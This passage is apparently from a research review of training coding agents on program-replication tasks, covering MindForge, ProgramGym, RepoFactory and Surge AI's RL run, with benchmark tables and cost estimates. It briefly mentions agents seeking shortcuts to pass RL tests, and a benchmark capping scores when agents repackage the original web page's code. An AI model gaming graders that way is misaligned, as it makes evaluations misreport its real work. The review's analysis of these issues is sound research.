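| NL2Repo-Bench, without tests | Write a Python library from the document alone | 18.92% | 23.48% | 4.56 |
| DeepSWE | Complete a long engineering task in existing code | 1.76% | 15.92% | 14.16 |
| FeatBench | Add a feature to existing code | 50.10% | 55.05% | 4.95 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Resolve an issue in a large codebase | 45.41% | 51.34% | 5.93 |
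| SWE-bench Multilingual | Resolve an issue in one of several languages | 62.55% | 67.77% | 5.22 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve an issue in a Python project | 68.80% | 73.84% | 5.04 |

The largest gain is on the benchmark in *RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which hardly differs from the training work because it is also a replication task. The agent gets a description of a library's functions and four sample tests, but it has no original to run. Hidden tests then compare the new code's output with the original library's, and the agent solves the task only if every output matches exactly. The tasks are small, each based on a test file that makes between one and 20 calls to the library.

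Because the benchmark's scoring is all-or-nothing, a modest improvement can greatly raise the score of a model with many near misses. In Zhang and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 68% of the individual C2Rust tests but solved fewer than half of the tasks. Still, Qwen3.6-27B's gain did not come from a weak starting point, since before training it already scored about as well as Sonnet 4.6 had with the same scaffold.

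On NL2Repo-Bench, the student gained more than twice as much when it had the tests. Failures fell by 28% with tests and by 6% without them. This resembles the contrast between MirrorCode and ProgramBench, where visible tests seemed to keep agents working productively. What the student learned from GLM-5.2 appears to help most when it gets feedback on what is still wrong.

DeepSWE had the second-largest gain, although its tasks involve changing existing code and look different from rebuilding a program. The student solved 18 of 113 tasks, up from two before training. It failed both tasks the original model had solved, so individual results depend partly on luck. But *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that another model's DeepSWE score varied by only about two points between runs, far less than the 14-point gain here.

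The student gained more on DeepSWE than on FeatBench and the SWE-bench tasks, where it improved by about five points each time. This may be because DeepSWE's tasks are designed to be long, and the student had practiced on long tasks.

These smaller gains are probably real. Chen and colleagues ran those four benchmarks three times per model, and every result in the table remained statistically significant after they corrected for nine comparisons. The FeatBench result is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 9.7 points. However, the team trained only one student, so the tests do not cover variation between training runs, and a second run could have produced somewhat different gains.

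Overlap between the training and test projects also had little effect. Only 17 test tasks used a project that was also in the training set, and the student solved just one more of them than the original model did.

### Longer attempts and quicker edits

After training, the model worked much longer on each ProgramBench task. Its average number of tool calls rose from 174 to 373, and its token use rose from 10.1 million to 58.2 million per task.

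The token figure exaggerates the extra work, because the model rereads the conversation before each new command and the total counts every rereading. If the conversation grows steadily, then roughly:

total tokens = tool calls × final conversation length / 2

Before training, conversations peaked at an average of 115,000 tokens, which gives 174 × 115,000 / 2, or about 10 million. After training, they peaked at 262,000, which gives 49 million. Conversations became only 2.3 times as long, but the cost of running the model rose far more.

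The student made twice as many tool calls as GLM-5.2 had in the training trajectories. But the team had kept only teacher attempts that fit the student's training limit and later gave the student a context window about twice that size, so the higher count doesn't mean that the student was more thorough than its teacher.

The student also acted on its conclusions more often. Chen and colleagues sorted the steps in each attempt into types, such as reasoning, inspecting files and editing. The share of reasoning steps followed immediately by an edit to the program rose from 27.8% before training to 50.1% after. For GLM-5.2, it was 61.4% on the training programs. Immediately after steps spent recovering from a failure, the share of edits rose from 31.8% to 48.8%.

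One example comes from Dropbear, a program for secure remote logins. The original Qwen model found that its copy printed the wrong help text and correctly identified the function that needed fixing. It then reran the same help command instead of editing the function. It took 30 steps to change the code, and 16 of the steps in between repeated that command. On a different program, the trained model found that its copy's help text had the wrong layout, identified the cause and edited the code in its next step.

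Editing sooner is not always better, since an agent sometimes needs to investigate first. Long attempts aren't necessary for a good score. GPT-5.5, which outscored the student on ProgramBench, averaged only 25 tool calls per task at its high reasoning setting.

The student also explored the original programs more thoroughly, which is a more convincing sign of improvement. Chen and colleagues replayed every command that each model tried on the 200 ProgramBench originals and measured line coverage. The original Qwen model's commands ran 49.3% of the lines on average, and the student's ran 58.4%. The student's coverage was higher on 154 programs and lower on 11.

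This addresses a weakness that ProgramBench exposed, but it can't directly explain the gains on SWE-bench, because those tasks have no original program to explore. The team analyzed behavior only on ProgramBench, so it is unknown whether the student also worked longer or edited sooner elsewhere.

### A better fit with one scaffold

The student learned from attempts made in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, and Chen and colleagues ran every benchmark in the same scaffold. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to work well in it.

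Scores from other scaffolds make this a serious possibility. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* gives the original model's scores in the company's own scaffold. *Qwen3.6 27B UD MLX 6bit*, a copy of that model card, adds a SWE-bench Multilingual score. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran the same model in a simple scaffold they built at Amazon.

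| Benchmark | Before training, mini-SWE-agent | After training, mini-SWE-agent | Before training, Alibaba's scaffold | Before training, Amazon's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.8% | 73.8% | 77.2% | 76.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 45.4% | 51.3% | 53.5% | 51.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 62.6% | 67.8% | 71.3% | – |

In these other scaffolds, the original model did as well as the trained one or better. The SWE-bench Pro comparison is the weakest because Alibaba corrected some of the tasks, and because Gupta and colleagues found that the benchmark's public containers reveal later project history. But on SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold improved the score more than the training did.

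Fine-tuning can make a model dependent on one scaffold. *FailForge* (2026) describes a model trained only on trajectories from the OpenHands scaffold. When the researchers moved the model to Claude Code, it tried to call OpenHands tools that did not exist there.

Mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line, so there are few tools to learn. The share of failed commands fell only from 11.0% to 9.4%, which suggests that the original model could already operate it. If the scaffold matters here, it is more likely to matter through habits, such as how long the model keeps working without being instructed to continue.

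Chen and colleagues did not run both models in a second scaffold, which would have shown how much of the gain carries over to it. If the trained model scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified in Alibaba's scaffold, for example, training would have added about as much there as in mini-SWE-agent. If it scored 77%, most of the measured improvement would be specific to mini-SWE-agent.

### The teacher, the tasks or the effort

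GLM-5.2 is a stronger coding model than the student, Qwen3.6-27B, so imitating it on any coding task might have helped as much as imitating its work on rebuilding programs. Training another copy of Qwen3.6-27B on the same number of tokens from GLM-5.2's attempts at bug fixes or new features, then comparing the two students, could settle this. *MindForge* does not include such a control in its main results or appendices.

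In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment with other tasks. They had GLM-4.7, an earlier model in the same family as GLM-5.2, attempt tasks from 95 sources, then trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model on about 10,000 trajectories from each source. The trained models scored anywhere from 0% to 32% on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so the choice of training tasks matters a great deal even when the teacher is the same.

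The choice of teacher also affects scores. When Raoof and colleagues kept the tasks the same and tried five teachers, scores on those 100 tasks ranged from 22% to 33%. GPT-5.3-Codex was the worst teacher, even though it was the strongest of the five models.

These results make it unlikely that GLM-5.2's work on just any task would have produced the same gains. But they give a reason to doubt that rebuilding programs is the best training for fixing bugs. Training on something close to the test usually worked best. The best source for SWE-bench was a set of artificially created bugs, and the best source for a benchmark of command-line tasks was questions from a computer-help forum.

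By that standard, MindForge's result on NL2Repo-Bench is respectable. *DeNovoSWE* (2026) trained models to build whole repositories from documents, which is almost exactly the task in NL2Repo-Bench, and raised the score of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters from 23.5% to 27.1%. MindForge's student gained slightly more without tests, from 18.9% to 23.5%, although it had practiced a different task. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different students, teachers and scaffolds.

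Length is harder to separate from the type of task. Chen and colleagues note that 95% of the trajectories in earlier training sets fit within 32,000 tokens, while theirs average 177,000. Raoof and colleagues found that discarding very short trajectories improved training, even when they kept the total number of tokens the same. Their cutoff was only five turns, so the finding may not extend to trajectories of 180 turns. Still, a set of ordinary bug fixes would differ from MindForge's data in both length and subject, so a fair control would need long tasks of another kind.

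If task length is what matters, rebuilding programs would still be useful because it is an easy way to produce long tasks. But any other source of long tasks should then work about as well, and exact copying would have no special value.

Extra effort at test time could also account for much of the improvement. On RepoZero's Python-to-JavaScript tasks, DeepSeek V3.1 solved 43.8% in mini-SWE-agent. Zhang and colleagues then added a second agent that ran new inputs through the original library and sent any mismatches back for correction. With up to two rounds of correction, the same model solved 52.1% without any additional training. The corrections gave the model information from the original library that it would not normally have had, but it had also needed to be pushed to keep checking its work.

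Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. Gupta and colleagues told Claude models to "make 50+ tool calls", which shifted them from thinking toward trying things out. Chen and colleagues could have given the original Qwen model a similar instruction, or stopped the student once it had used as many tokens as the original. Either test would show whether the student does better work per token or just more work.

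I think the extra effort is more than an artifact, since persistence is part of what Mechanize hoped to teach. If it carries over to issue resolution, that is a form of transfer. But it is a smaller achievement than better judgment or deeper knowledge of programming, since a prompt or a different scaffold might produce it without training.

### How far the transfer reaches

*MindForge* supports the fairly narrow claim that a model trained to imitate a stronger model at rebuilding 562 programs got better at several other kinds of coding, at least in the scaffold it trained in. The gains on SWE-bench are stronger evidence for this than the gain on RepoZero, because fixing an issue in visible code is a different task from copying a hidden program.

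Imitation and RL can produce different amounts of transfer from the same tasks, so the experiment can't show what RL on these programs would do. RL would need test suites, which MindForge didn't use, and agents could look for shortcuts to passing them. RL could also make a model better than its teacher, or teach it to earn points in ways that don't help with other work.

Every benchmark in *MindForge* also consists of coding tasks with a fixed grader. Raoof and colleagues tested more widely. They trained mainly on software and computer-use tasks, but also tested their largest model on medical records and financial analysis. Its score rose from 7% to 48% on medical records and from 9% to 44% on financial analysis. Much of that gain may come from learning basic agent skills, which the original model lacked and Qwen3.6-27B already had.

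Even those tasks have answers a computer can check. Nobody has tested whether MindForge's student got better at choosing which feature to build or which experiment to run, or at writing code that another programmer could easily change.

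## ProgramGym: how many programs can become training tasks

MindForge produced 1,002 working programs but no tests, so a lab would have to write graders before using them for RL. *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, October 2026) turns GitHub repositories into replication tasks that come with a grader, a reference program and a sandbox. This makes it a good check on Mechanize's claim that existing software can supply an enormous number of tasks.

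### A loop that repairs builds and tests

The pipeline starts from repositories with at least 200 stars whose main language is C, C++, Go or Rust. For each one, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Claude Code scaffold writes two scripts. The first downloads the compiler and libraries, with internet access but without the project's source. The second compiles the program offline. If both work, the sandbox has what another agent will need to compile its own copy offline.

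Old projects often fail to build with new tools. Version 4.0 of the build tool CMake, for example, rejects projects that declare compatibility only with very old versions. When a script fails, the pipeline gives the agent the error log and a suggested fix, but drops the project after four failed attempts. One offline build stopped because the sandbox lacked a package for the OpenEXR image format. The agent read the log, added the package to the download script and succeeded on the next attempt.

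The pipeline then splits the source code into modules and assigns each to a separate agent, which writes tests over several rounds. A test must meet four conditions:

- The original program passes it.
- The original gets the same result on a second run.
- A dummy program with no meaningful output fails it.
- A scan for weak tests, such as ones that check only the exit code, finds no serious fault.

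ProgramBench used similar checks and also measured coverage. ProgramGym adds an analysis of which functions call which, so an agent can trace untested code back to a command that reaches it. While testing COLMAP, a program that reconstructs 3D scenes from photographs, an agent skipped one function because it thought only a full reconstruction would run it. The analysis showed that a small standalone command also used the function, and testing that path raised the module's coverage from 36% to 45%.

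The result was 1,648 environments with 665,512 tests, an average of 404 per program. The tests cover 73% of the code on average, compared with 80% in ProgramBench's sample. A faulty copy is more likely to pass a smaller suite. Under the simple model in the section on ProgramBench, a copy that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs would pass all 404 tests 67% of the time, compared with 46% for ProgramBench's median suite.

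Agents wrote 98.5% of the tests from scratch and adapted the rest from the developers' own tests. Most of the cost went into writing the tests. The 1,648 environments took 136.77 billion tokens, or about 83 million each. At 10 cents to $1 per million tokens, that is $8 to $83 per environment, well below the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain's interviewees usually reported for a training task.

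### Why 1,648 out of 30,459 is not a success rate

Yang, Bao and colleagues found 41,833 repositories on GitHub. They removed those with unsuitable metadata, those already in coding benchmarks and those without build files, which left 30,459 candidates. The 1,648 finished environments are 5.4% of that pool, but the team lacked the resources to process all of it and does not state how many candidates it tried. The success rate is therefore at least 5.4% and may be several times higher. For example, it would be about 33% if the team tried 5,000 repositories.

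Many candidates failed because they did not build on Linux, needed a display, or took more than an hour to compile. Libraries also failed because they contain no standalone program to run.

In MindForge, Chen and colleagues turned 45% of their 2,235 candidates into working programs. Their lists of command-line tools contain few libraries, and no program could fail at a test-writing stage.

*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) gives a clearer measure of how much repair helps. It describes RepoFactory, a pipeline for Python projects in which the agent works from a written specification and cannot run the original. The researchers drew 500 random repositories from those that had passed their filters. Allowing up to three repair steps raised the number that became valid tasks from 169 (34%) without repairs to 347 (69%).

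*DeNovoSWE* also has agents build Python projects from documents. It keeps a project only if at least 90% of the developers' tests pass in the rebuilt sandbox and those tests cover more than half of the code. The existing documentation is rarely complete enough to work from, so agents write a new version. One agent drafts a chapter on each capability, another looks for functions the chapter leaves out, and a third fills the gaps.

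| Collection | Tasks | Languages | What the agent works from | Who wrote the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramGym | 1,648 | C, C++, Go, Rust | Running program and documentation | Mostly agents |
| MindForge | 1,002 | 15 languages | Running program and documentation | No test suites |
| RepoFactory | 10,159 | Python | Written specification | Developers, with revisions by agents |
| DeNovoSWE | 4,818 | Python | Written documentation | Developers |

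The Python collections are larger partly because they reuse the developers' tests, which call functions by name. The specification therefore has to list those names, which leaves the agent less to discover and less freedom in designing the program.

### Counting toward 10,000 years

Mechanize put the task time that RL would need at about 10,000 years of work around the clock:

10,000 years × 8,760 hours = 87.6 million hours

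Epoch AI guessed that an engineer would need 80 to 680 hours to rebuild gotree, which has about 16,000 lines. Dividing by those figures gives:

87.6 million / 680 ≈ 129,000 programs

87.6 million / 80 ≈ 1.1 million programs

Most of ProgramGym's programs are shorter than gotree. Yang, Bao and colleagues rate the complexity of each repository as

complexity = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + dependencies) − 2

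and call it easy if the result is below 2. That happens when the number of lines, multiplied by one plus the number of dependencies, is below 10,000. A program as long as gotree can't qualify, even with no dependencies. Since 1,492 of the 1,648 tasks are easy, at most 156 of the programs are as long as gotree.

Some very large projects raise the average to 11,049 lines. If rebuilding time is proportional to program length, the collection's 18.2 million lines would take 91,000 to 774,000 hours to rebuild. The table converts this to years of round-the-clock work and applies the same average length to the whole candidate pool.

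| Source of tasks | Programs | Task time |
|---|---|---|
| ProgramGym's finished environments | 1,648 | 10 to 88 years |
| Every ProgramGym candidate, if all of them worked | 30,459 | 190 to 1,630 years |
| Mechanize's target, in programs of gotree's length | 129,000 to 1.1 million | 10,000 years |

Even if every candidate worked, the pool would supply at most about a sixth of the target. But the target is uncertain. Under one set of assumptions in the section on the Mechanize proposal, it drops to 570 years, which the pool might cover.

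Finding enough suitable programs is harder than paying to turn them into environments. ProgramGym used an average of 83 million tokens to build each environment. At that rate, 129,000 to 1.1 million environments would take 11 to 91 trillion tokens, or $11 million to $91 million at $1 per million tokens. Longer programs would cost more, but this is still much less than the $1 billion a year that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments.

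### Stretching the supply

Deleting single features, as Cursor did, produces many tasks from one codebase. But Mechanize measures the total in hours, so splitting a 200-hour program into 20 tasks of about ten hours each still adds only 200 hours. The method is most useful for programs such as FFmpeg, which are too large for current agents to rebuild whole but have many features that an agent could rebuild one at a time.

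Assigning a different programming language adds hours, because the same tests can grade a copy in Go and another in Ada. But the agent probably learns less from the second copy, because it has to discover the same behavior again.

A lab could also change the original programs. When a task looks too small, RepoFactory's agents extend the original code, the specification and the tests together. They keep a change only if the original still passes the tests and a structural measure, such as the amount of code, improves. This should also work for replication tasks, and an altered program would be harder to rebuild from memory.

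Including graphical software would make many more programs available as training tasks. Alibaba's *RecreationWorld* (2026) has agents rebuild applications on Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web. Its tests click through the original and the copy, read text and button states using the operating system's accessibility tools, and have a model judge screenshots. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 58.1% on the benchmark but passed every non-visual test on only 2.8% of the applications.

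These tasks are expensive to attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 took about four hours and $90.50 per Windows application through the standard interface, so an RL group of 16 attempts would cost about $1,450. Letting the model write short programs that combined several clicks cut the cost to $41.58 per attempt with little change in quality.

Websites also weaken one of the defenses that command-line tasks rely on. A browser has to receive a page's code to display it, so the agent can read that code too. *RecreationWorld* therefore caps the score when it detects that an agent has repackaged the original page.

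*SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by letting agents see only the screen and use only a pointer and keyboard. Its 54 targets include Notion, Spotify and the flashcard app AnkiDroid. Grading needs much more human work than in ProgramGym. One person explores each application and takes 20 to 40 screenshots, a model drafts a checklist, and a second person corrects it. A judge model then tries each item on the agent's copy. The best agent system fully reproduced 22.9% of the requirements.

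*ChiProgramBench* (2026) extends the idea to hardware. Agents send signals to the pins of a simulated chip and design a circuit that behaves the same way. A design that passes every test earns extra credit for using less power, area or time, so it can outscore the original. The benchmark has only 18 designs, but it scores efficiency, which ProgramBench does not.

### What reduces it

A sandbox with no internet rules out programs that depend on an online service. Chen and colleagues lost 46% of their candidates at screening, partly for this reason. The problem is worse for websites. Xu and colleagues had to write 438 exclusion entries for 28 sites, covering features that one machine can't reproduce faithfully, such as payments, live data and collaboration between users.

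Duplicates and programs with similar functions make a large pool less varied than its size suggests. Yang, Bao and colleagues exclude forks and remove repositories that appear twice, but two independently written file managers can both remain in the pool. RepoFactory provides some evidence that variety has not run out at the current scale. Its student model scored 36.5% on NL2Repo-Bench after training on 3,000 environments and 46.4% after training on 5,577, with no sign of leveling off.

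Licences could rule out more programs than these collections suggest. ProgramGym requires only that GitHub list some licence for the repository, as a check that the metadata is complete, and does not check what the licence allows. *RecreationWorld* enforces redistribution requirements on the applications it uses. Such terms matter more to a company that sells or publishes environments, since it passes on copies of the original program, than to a lab that keeps the programs to itself. Commercial software is harder to use in either case, because its licences often prohibit reverse engineering. That affects Mechanize's plan to move on to professional software and games.

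Programs also stop being useful once a model can rebuild them reliably. If a model produces a perfect copy in 95% of attempts, 66% of groups of eight attempts will contain only perfect copies and provide no training signal. Epoch AI has already dropped MirrorCode's ten small programs from its leaderboard.

Very large programs have the opposite problem of being too hard. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) had 13 models build projects from scratch, and the average score fell from 0.393 on projects with about six modules to 0.038 on those with about 119. Yang, Bao and colleagues favored small programs because tasks far beyond a model's ability yield almost no successful attempts to learn from.

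RepoFactory had Qwen3.8-Max, a much larger model than the student, attempt each of its 10,159 environments five times. Only 5,577 environments yielded an attempt that scored above 0.5 and passed the other quality checks. The other 45% contributed nothing to the training data, although RL with partial credit might still have used some of them.

### Training compared with a better scaffold

Yang, Bao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempt the ProgramGym tasks in Claude Code, and selected attempts by the share of tests passed. Claude Code condenses a conversation when it gets too long, and the team split attempts into separate trajectories at those points. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on the resulting 64,505 trajectories.

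They also built a scaffold, Program-Agent, that divides the work into separate sessions. An analyst explores the original program and writes notes on how it behaves. An implementer, who can't run the original, writes the copy from those notes. A reviewer then runs both programs and lists the differences for the implementer to fix. The cycle allows five rounds of implementation, and if a new version doesn't compile, the scaffold can return to the last version that compiled.

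The team tested both approaches on the 200 programs in ProgramBench:

| Model | Scaffold | Average share of tests passed | Tasks with at least 95% passed | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 34.87% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained | Claude Code | 42.84% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Program-Agent | 55.71% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained | Program-Agent | 56.25% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
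| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Code | 57.68% | 4.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Program-Agent | 58.97% | 5.0% | 0% |

In Claude Code, training raised the average by eight points but reduced the number of nearly perfect copies from seven to three. A drop that small could be chance, but the number of programs with at least 75% of tests passed also fell, from 36 (18%) to 19 (9.5%). The higher average must therefore have come from programs on which the original model did badly.

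The teacher's limits may explain this. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passes at least 95% of the tests on only nine ProgramBench programs, so a student that imitates it trains on many decent partial copies and few nearly finished ones. Selecting attempts more strictly would not necessarily help, because a strict threshold removes most of the hard projects along with the bad attempts. In *DeNovoSWE*, a student trained only on attempts that passed at least 95% of the tests scored 25.0% on NL2Repo-Bench. Lowering the threshold to 60% raised the score to 26.4%, and a sliding threshold, from 90% for the easiest projects to 60% for the hardest, raised it to 27.1%.

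Program-Agent helped Qwen3.8-27B far more than training did, adding almost 21 points without changing the model. Most of that gain seems to come from the reviews. With one round of implementation, which includes no review, the trained model scored 43.49%, about the same as in Claude Code. It scored 54.13% with three rounds and 56.25% with five. The reviewer gives the implementer a list of known failures, much as the visible tests do in MirrorCode.

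With the Program-Agent scaffold, training added only 0.54 points, too little to distinguish from chance in a single evaluation. Training and the scaffold probably fix mostly the same weaknesses, such as stopping before the copy is complete. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already did well in Claude Code, gained only 1.3 points from Program-Agent.

Another possible explanation is that the student learned habits that suit Claude Code, the scaffold used for all the training attempts, but are of little use in Program-Agent's separate roles. Training on attempts made in Program-Agent would help distinguish between the two explanations.

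For a company that only wants to copy a program, these results favor spending on the scaffold first. They are weaker evidence about Mechanize's larger hope. Program-Agent's reviews need an original to compare with, so they can't help with work that has none. Habits learned in training might help there, but Yang, Bao and colleagues tested their model only on ProgramBench, so their results can't show whether it learned any that do.

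The claim that the 27-billion-parameter model beats some flagship models also needs context, because the comparison scores, such as 50.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, come from earlier in 2026 and from the simpler mini-SWE-agent scaffold. By the stricter measure, the share of tasks with at least 95% of tests passed, the best Program-Agent result is 5.5%, and the best comparison model reaches 4.5%. But GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, which the comparison leaves out, had already reached 13.5% in May.

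### Evidence from the other collections

*RepoFactory* comes closer to the control experiment missing from *MindForge*. It used one teacher to produce about 11,000 trajectories from each of six open collections of software engineering tasks, such as bug fixes, and trained a separate copy of the same Qwen model on each collection's trajectories. The best of these six copies reached 68.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing issues, while another copy, trained on whole projects, reached 72.2%.

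This suggests that training on building whole projects can improve bug fixing more than training on bug fixing itself. But five of the six comparison models did worse than the untrained model, which scored 65.8%, so the training method may have been a poor fit for those collections. The experiment also matched the number of trajectories but not their length, so longer practice could explain the difference.

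*RecreationWorld* tests transfer to a wider range of work. Alibaba trained two models on 35,000 attempts at rebuilding applications, which it selected by test results. Both models improved on five other benchmarks, by up to 17.9 points. One was ProgramBench, and two others involve operating a computer through its graphical interface as well as writing code. The exact size of the gains is uncertain because Alibaba measured them relative to the first checkpoint it evaluated and ran each task only once.

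### No public RL run on whole programs

The students in all of these projects learned by imitating a stronger model. As of early December 2026, no lab appears to have published an RL run that directly rewards an agent for reproducing a whole program. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes RL on software tasks, but those tasks come from past repository changes and feature requests. Cursor's RL tasks for Composer 2.5 are also limited to single features.

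Labs may be doing this privately, since Mechanize sells them environments, but ProgramGym's results suggest it would be difficult. DeepSeek-V4-Flash resolved none of the 200 ProgramBench tasks and Qwen3.8-27B resolved one, so either model would learn almost nothing from all-or-nothing rewards, and the lab would have to give partial credit. Training could also take a lot of computing time. If a lab ran 16 attempts per task and each took eight hours, as ProgramBench runs can, a single pass through the 1,648 environments would take about 211,000 hours of sandbox time.

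## Surge AI's experiment: training without a reference program

In October 2026, Surge AI published an RL run in which Mehta and colleagues trained a model on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts. Each task came with a precise specification, and hidden tests graded the result, but the agent had no reference program to run when it was unsure of the correct output.

Surge AI sells expert-made training data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a small set of such tasks is enough.

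### Credit for new behavior, none for breaking old behavior

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026) introduces the model that Surge started from, an open coding model built for long software projects. In 1,000 of the tasks, the agent received a real repository and a request for a specific change. Some tests checked the new behavior, and others checked that existing behavior still worked. The other 700 tasks asked for a result in a command-line environment, and the grader inspected the final state of the machine.

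For the repository tasks, the reward was:

reward = share of requested checks passed × (1 if every existing test still passes, otherwise 0)

Suppose a change has 12 requested checks and the repository has 100 existing tests. An attempt that passes three of the 12 checks and breaks no existing tests scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks one existing test scores 0. The command-line tasks had no existing tests, so their reward was the share of checks passed.

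The rule stops a model from trading old features for new ones, but it depends on very reliable tests. If each of the 100 existing tests failed at random once in 1,000 runs, a flawless attempt would score 0 about 10% of the time:

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 10%

An agent that rebuilds a program from scratch only has to avoid breaking its own earlier work. Cursor's feature-deletion tasks are more like Surge's, in which the agent must also avoid breaking code it didn't write.

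Surge used RL alone, so its model, unlike MindForge's student, had no stronger teacher to imitate. The run was short, with 108 rounds of 16 tasks and eight attempts at each task, or about 13,800 attempts in total. Each task came up about once. Surge did not train a second model on all-or-nothing rewards, so it is unclear how much the partial credit helped.

### Gains on six benchmarks

Mehta and colleagues tested the model on six benchmarks, four of which came out after Surge had collected its training tasks. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each gain.

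| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain in points | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

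Terminal-Bench 4 is a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3, so the table has only five independent sets of tasks. The pooled gain across those five is 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0. The overall improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although three of the six individual results could be.

The "before" scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 are public figures. When Surge did its own run of the untrained model on DeepSWE, the score was 26.5%, compared with the public figure of 31.0%. The public leaderboard uses four runs of the full set, according to Epoch AI, while Surge ran it once. A single run can evidently be off by several points, and every "after" score in the table comes from a single run.

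Extra effort might explain much of MindForge's gain, but this is less of a concern for Surge's model, which took fewer steps after training. The median fell from 150 to 98 steps on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. A step can contain a lot of reasoning, though, and Surge did not report total tokens.

The gains might also have depended on the training scaffold, so Surge tested the model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon in scaffolds the model had not trained in. Both scores rose, but one comparison uses a public baseline and the other covers only 20 tasks.

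Before training, the model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests of new behavior. One task listed 20 requirements for a feature in the web framework FastAPI. The untrained model built nearly all of it but wrote two standalone functions where the specification asked for methods of an object, and 16 of the 137 tests failed. The trained model wrote them as methods and passed every test. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and learned a better way of finishing work.

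### How little 20 tasks can show

SWE-Marathon is relevant to replication training mainly because many of its tasks are large copying jobs. Of its 20 tasks, eight reproduce libraries and tools, five clone products such as Slack and Excel, and seven involve machine learning or optimization. In one task, the agent writes a program that helps code editors analyze Java code, and Desai and colleagues compare its output with that of an established tool in 68,186 tests.

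The Slack clone has to run on three servers and keep working when the grader kills one of them. A model also tries the finished product in a browser. In one attempt, the clone passed all the automatic server tests, but the browser test showed that users could not get past the registration window.

Surge's model solved one of the 20 tasks before training and five after. One task needed a type of graphics processor that Surge did not have, so it counted as a failure both times.

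Solving four more tasks is weak evidence that training improved the model. If both versions had a 15% chance of solving each task, the trained version would still solve at least four more about 6% of the time. Such a gap is somewhat rarer with real tasks because they differ in difficulty. Surge would have needed about 50 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of confirming a true rise in the success rate from 5% to 25%.

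Desai and colleagues warn that one or two runs are too few to detect small differences on this benchmark, and they gave each system five attempts per task. None of the systems they tested in June exceeded 30%, including Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, but in July Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reported 40% for the same model in the same scaffold. A revision of the benchmark that month or a different reasoning setting may account for some of the difference, which is half as large as the gain Surge reported.

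### A compressor to test a decompressor

One task that Surge's model newly solved was to write a zstd decompressor in C using only the format's published specification. The task provides six public test files and has another 37 hidden tests, which cover features such as checksums and files compressed with a shared dictionary. The sandbox had no copy of zstd, so the model could not use it to make more test files. Instead, the model wrote its own compressor, compressed data with it, and checked that the decompressor recovered the original.

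This check can miss errors that the compressor and decompressor share. If the model misreads the specification and reverses the byte order of a length field, its compressor will write the bytes in the wrong order, its decompressor will read them in the same wrong order, and the test will pass. The public test files reduce this risk because the model did not make them, but six files can't cover every feature.

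Mehta and colleagues describe two other cases. In one, the task was to build a game console's hardware in the design language Verilog. The trained model also wrote an emulator in Python and compared it with the hardware design, instruction by instruction. In the other, the task was to write a program for solving two-dimensional equations. The untrained model wrongly treated the problem as one-dimensional, then tested its program on data based on the same mistake.

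The trained model used the method of manufactured solutions, which starts from the answer. The programmer picks a solution, works out by calculus which input would produce it, and checks whether the program gets back to the solution. A simple example uses the equation

−(u_xx + u_yy) = f

where u_xx and u_yy are the second derivatives of u in the two directions. If u = sin x sin y, then f must be 2 sin x sin y. A program that ignored the y direction would return 2 sin x sin y, twice the correct answer, and fail the test. This is a stronger check than the homemade compressor because the expected answer comes from mathematics instead of the model's reading of a specification.

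Such habits address a common failing. Desai and colleagues had a model review 526 failed attempts at SWE-Marathon tasks, and it found gaps in the agent's own testing in 524 of them. Such a high figure is to be expected, since an agent that submits a faulty program has nearly always failed to test for the fault. A more informative example is an agent that was extending an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in browsers. In its own testing, 34,212 checks passed and none failed. It then failed the official tests, partly because they included invalid programs that its own checks had wrongly accepted.

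### What a reference program might teach instead

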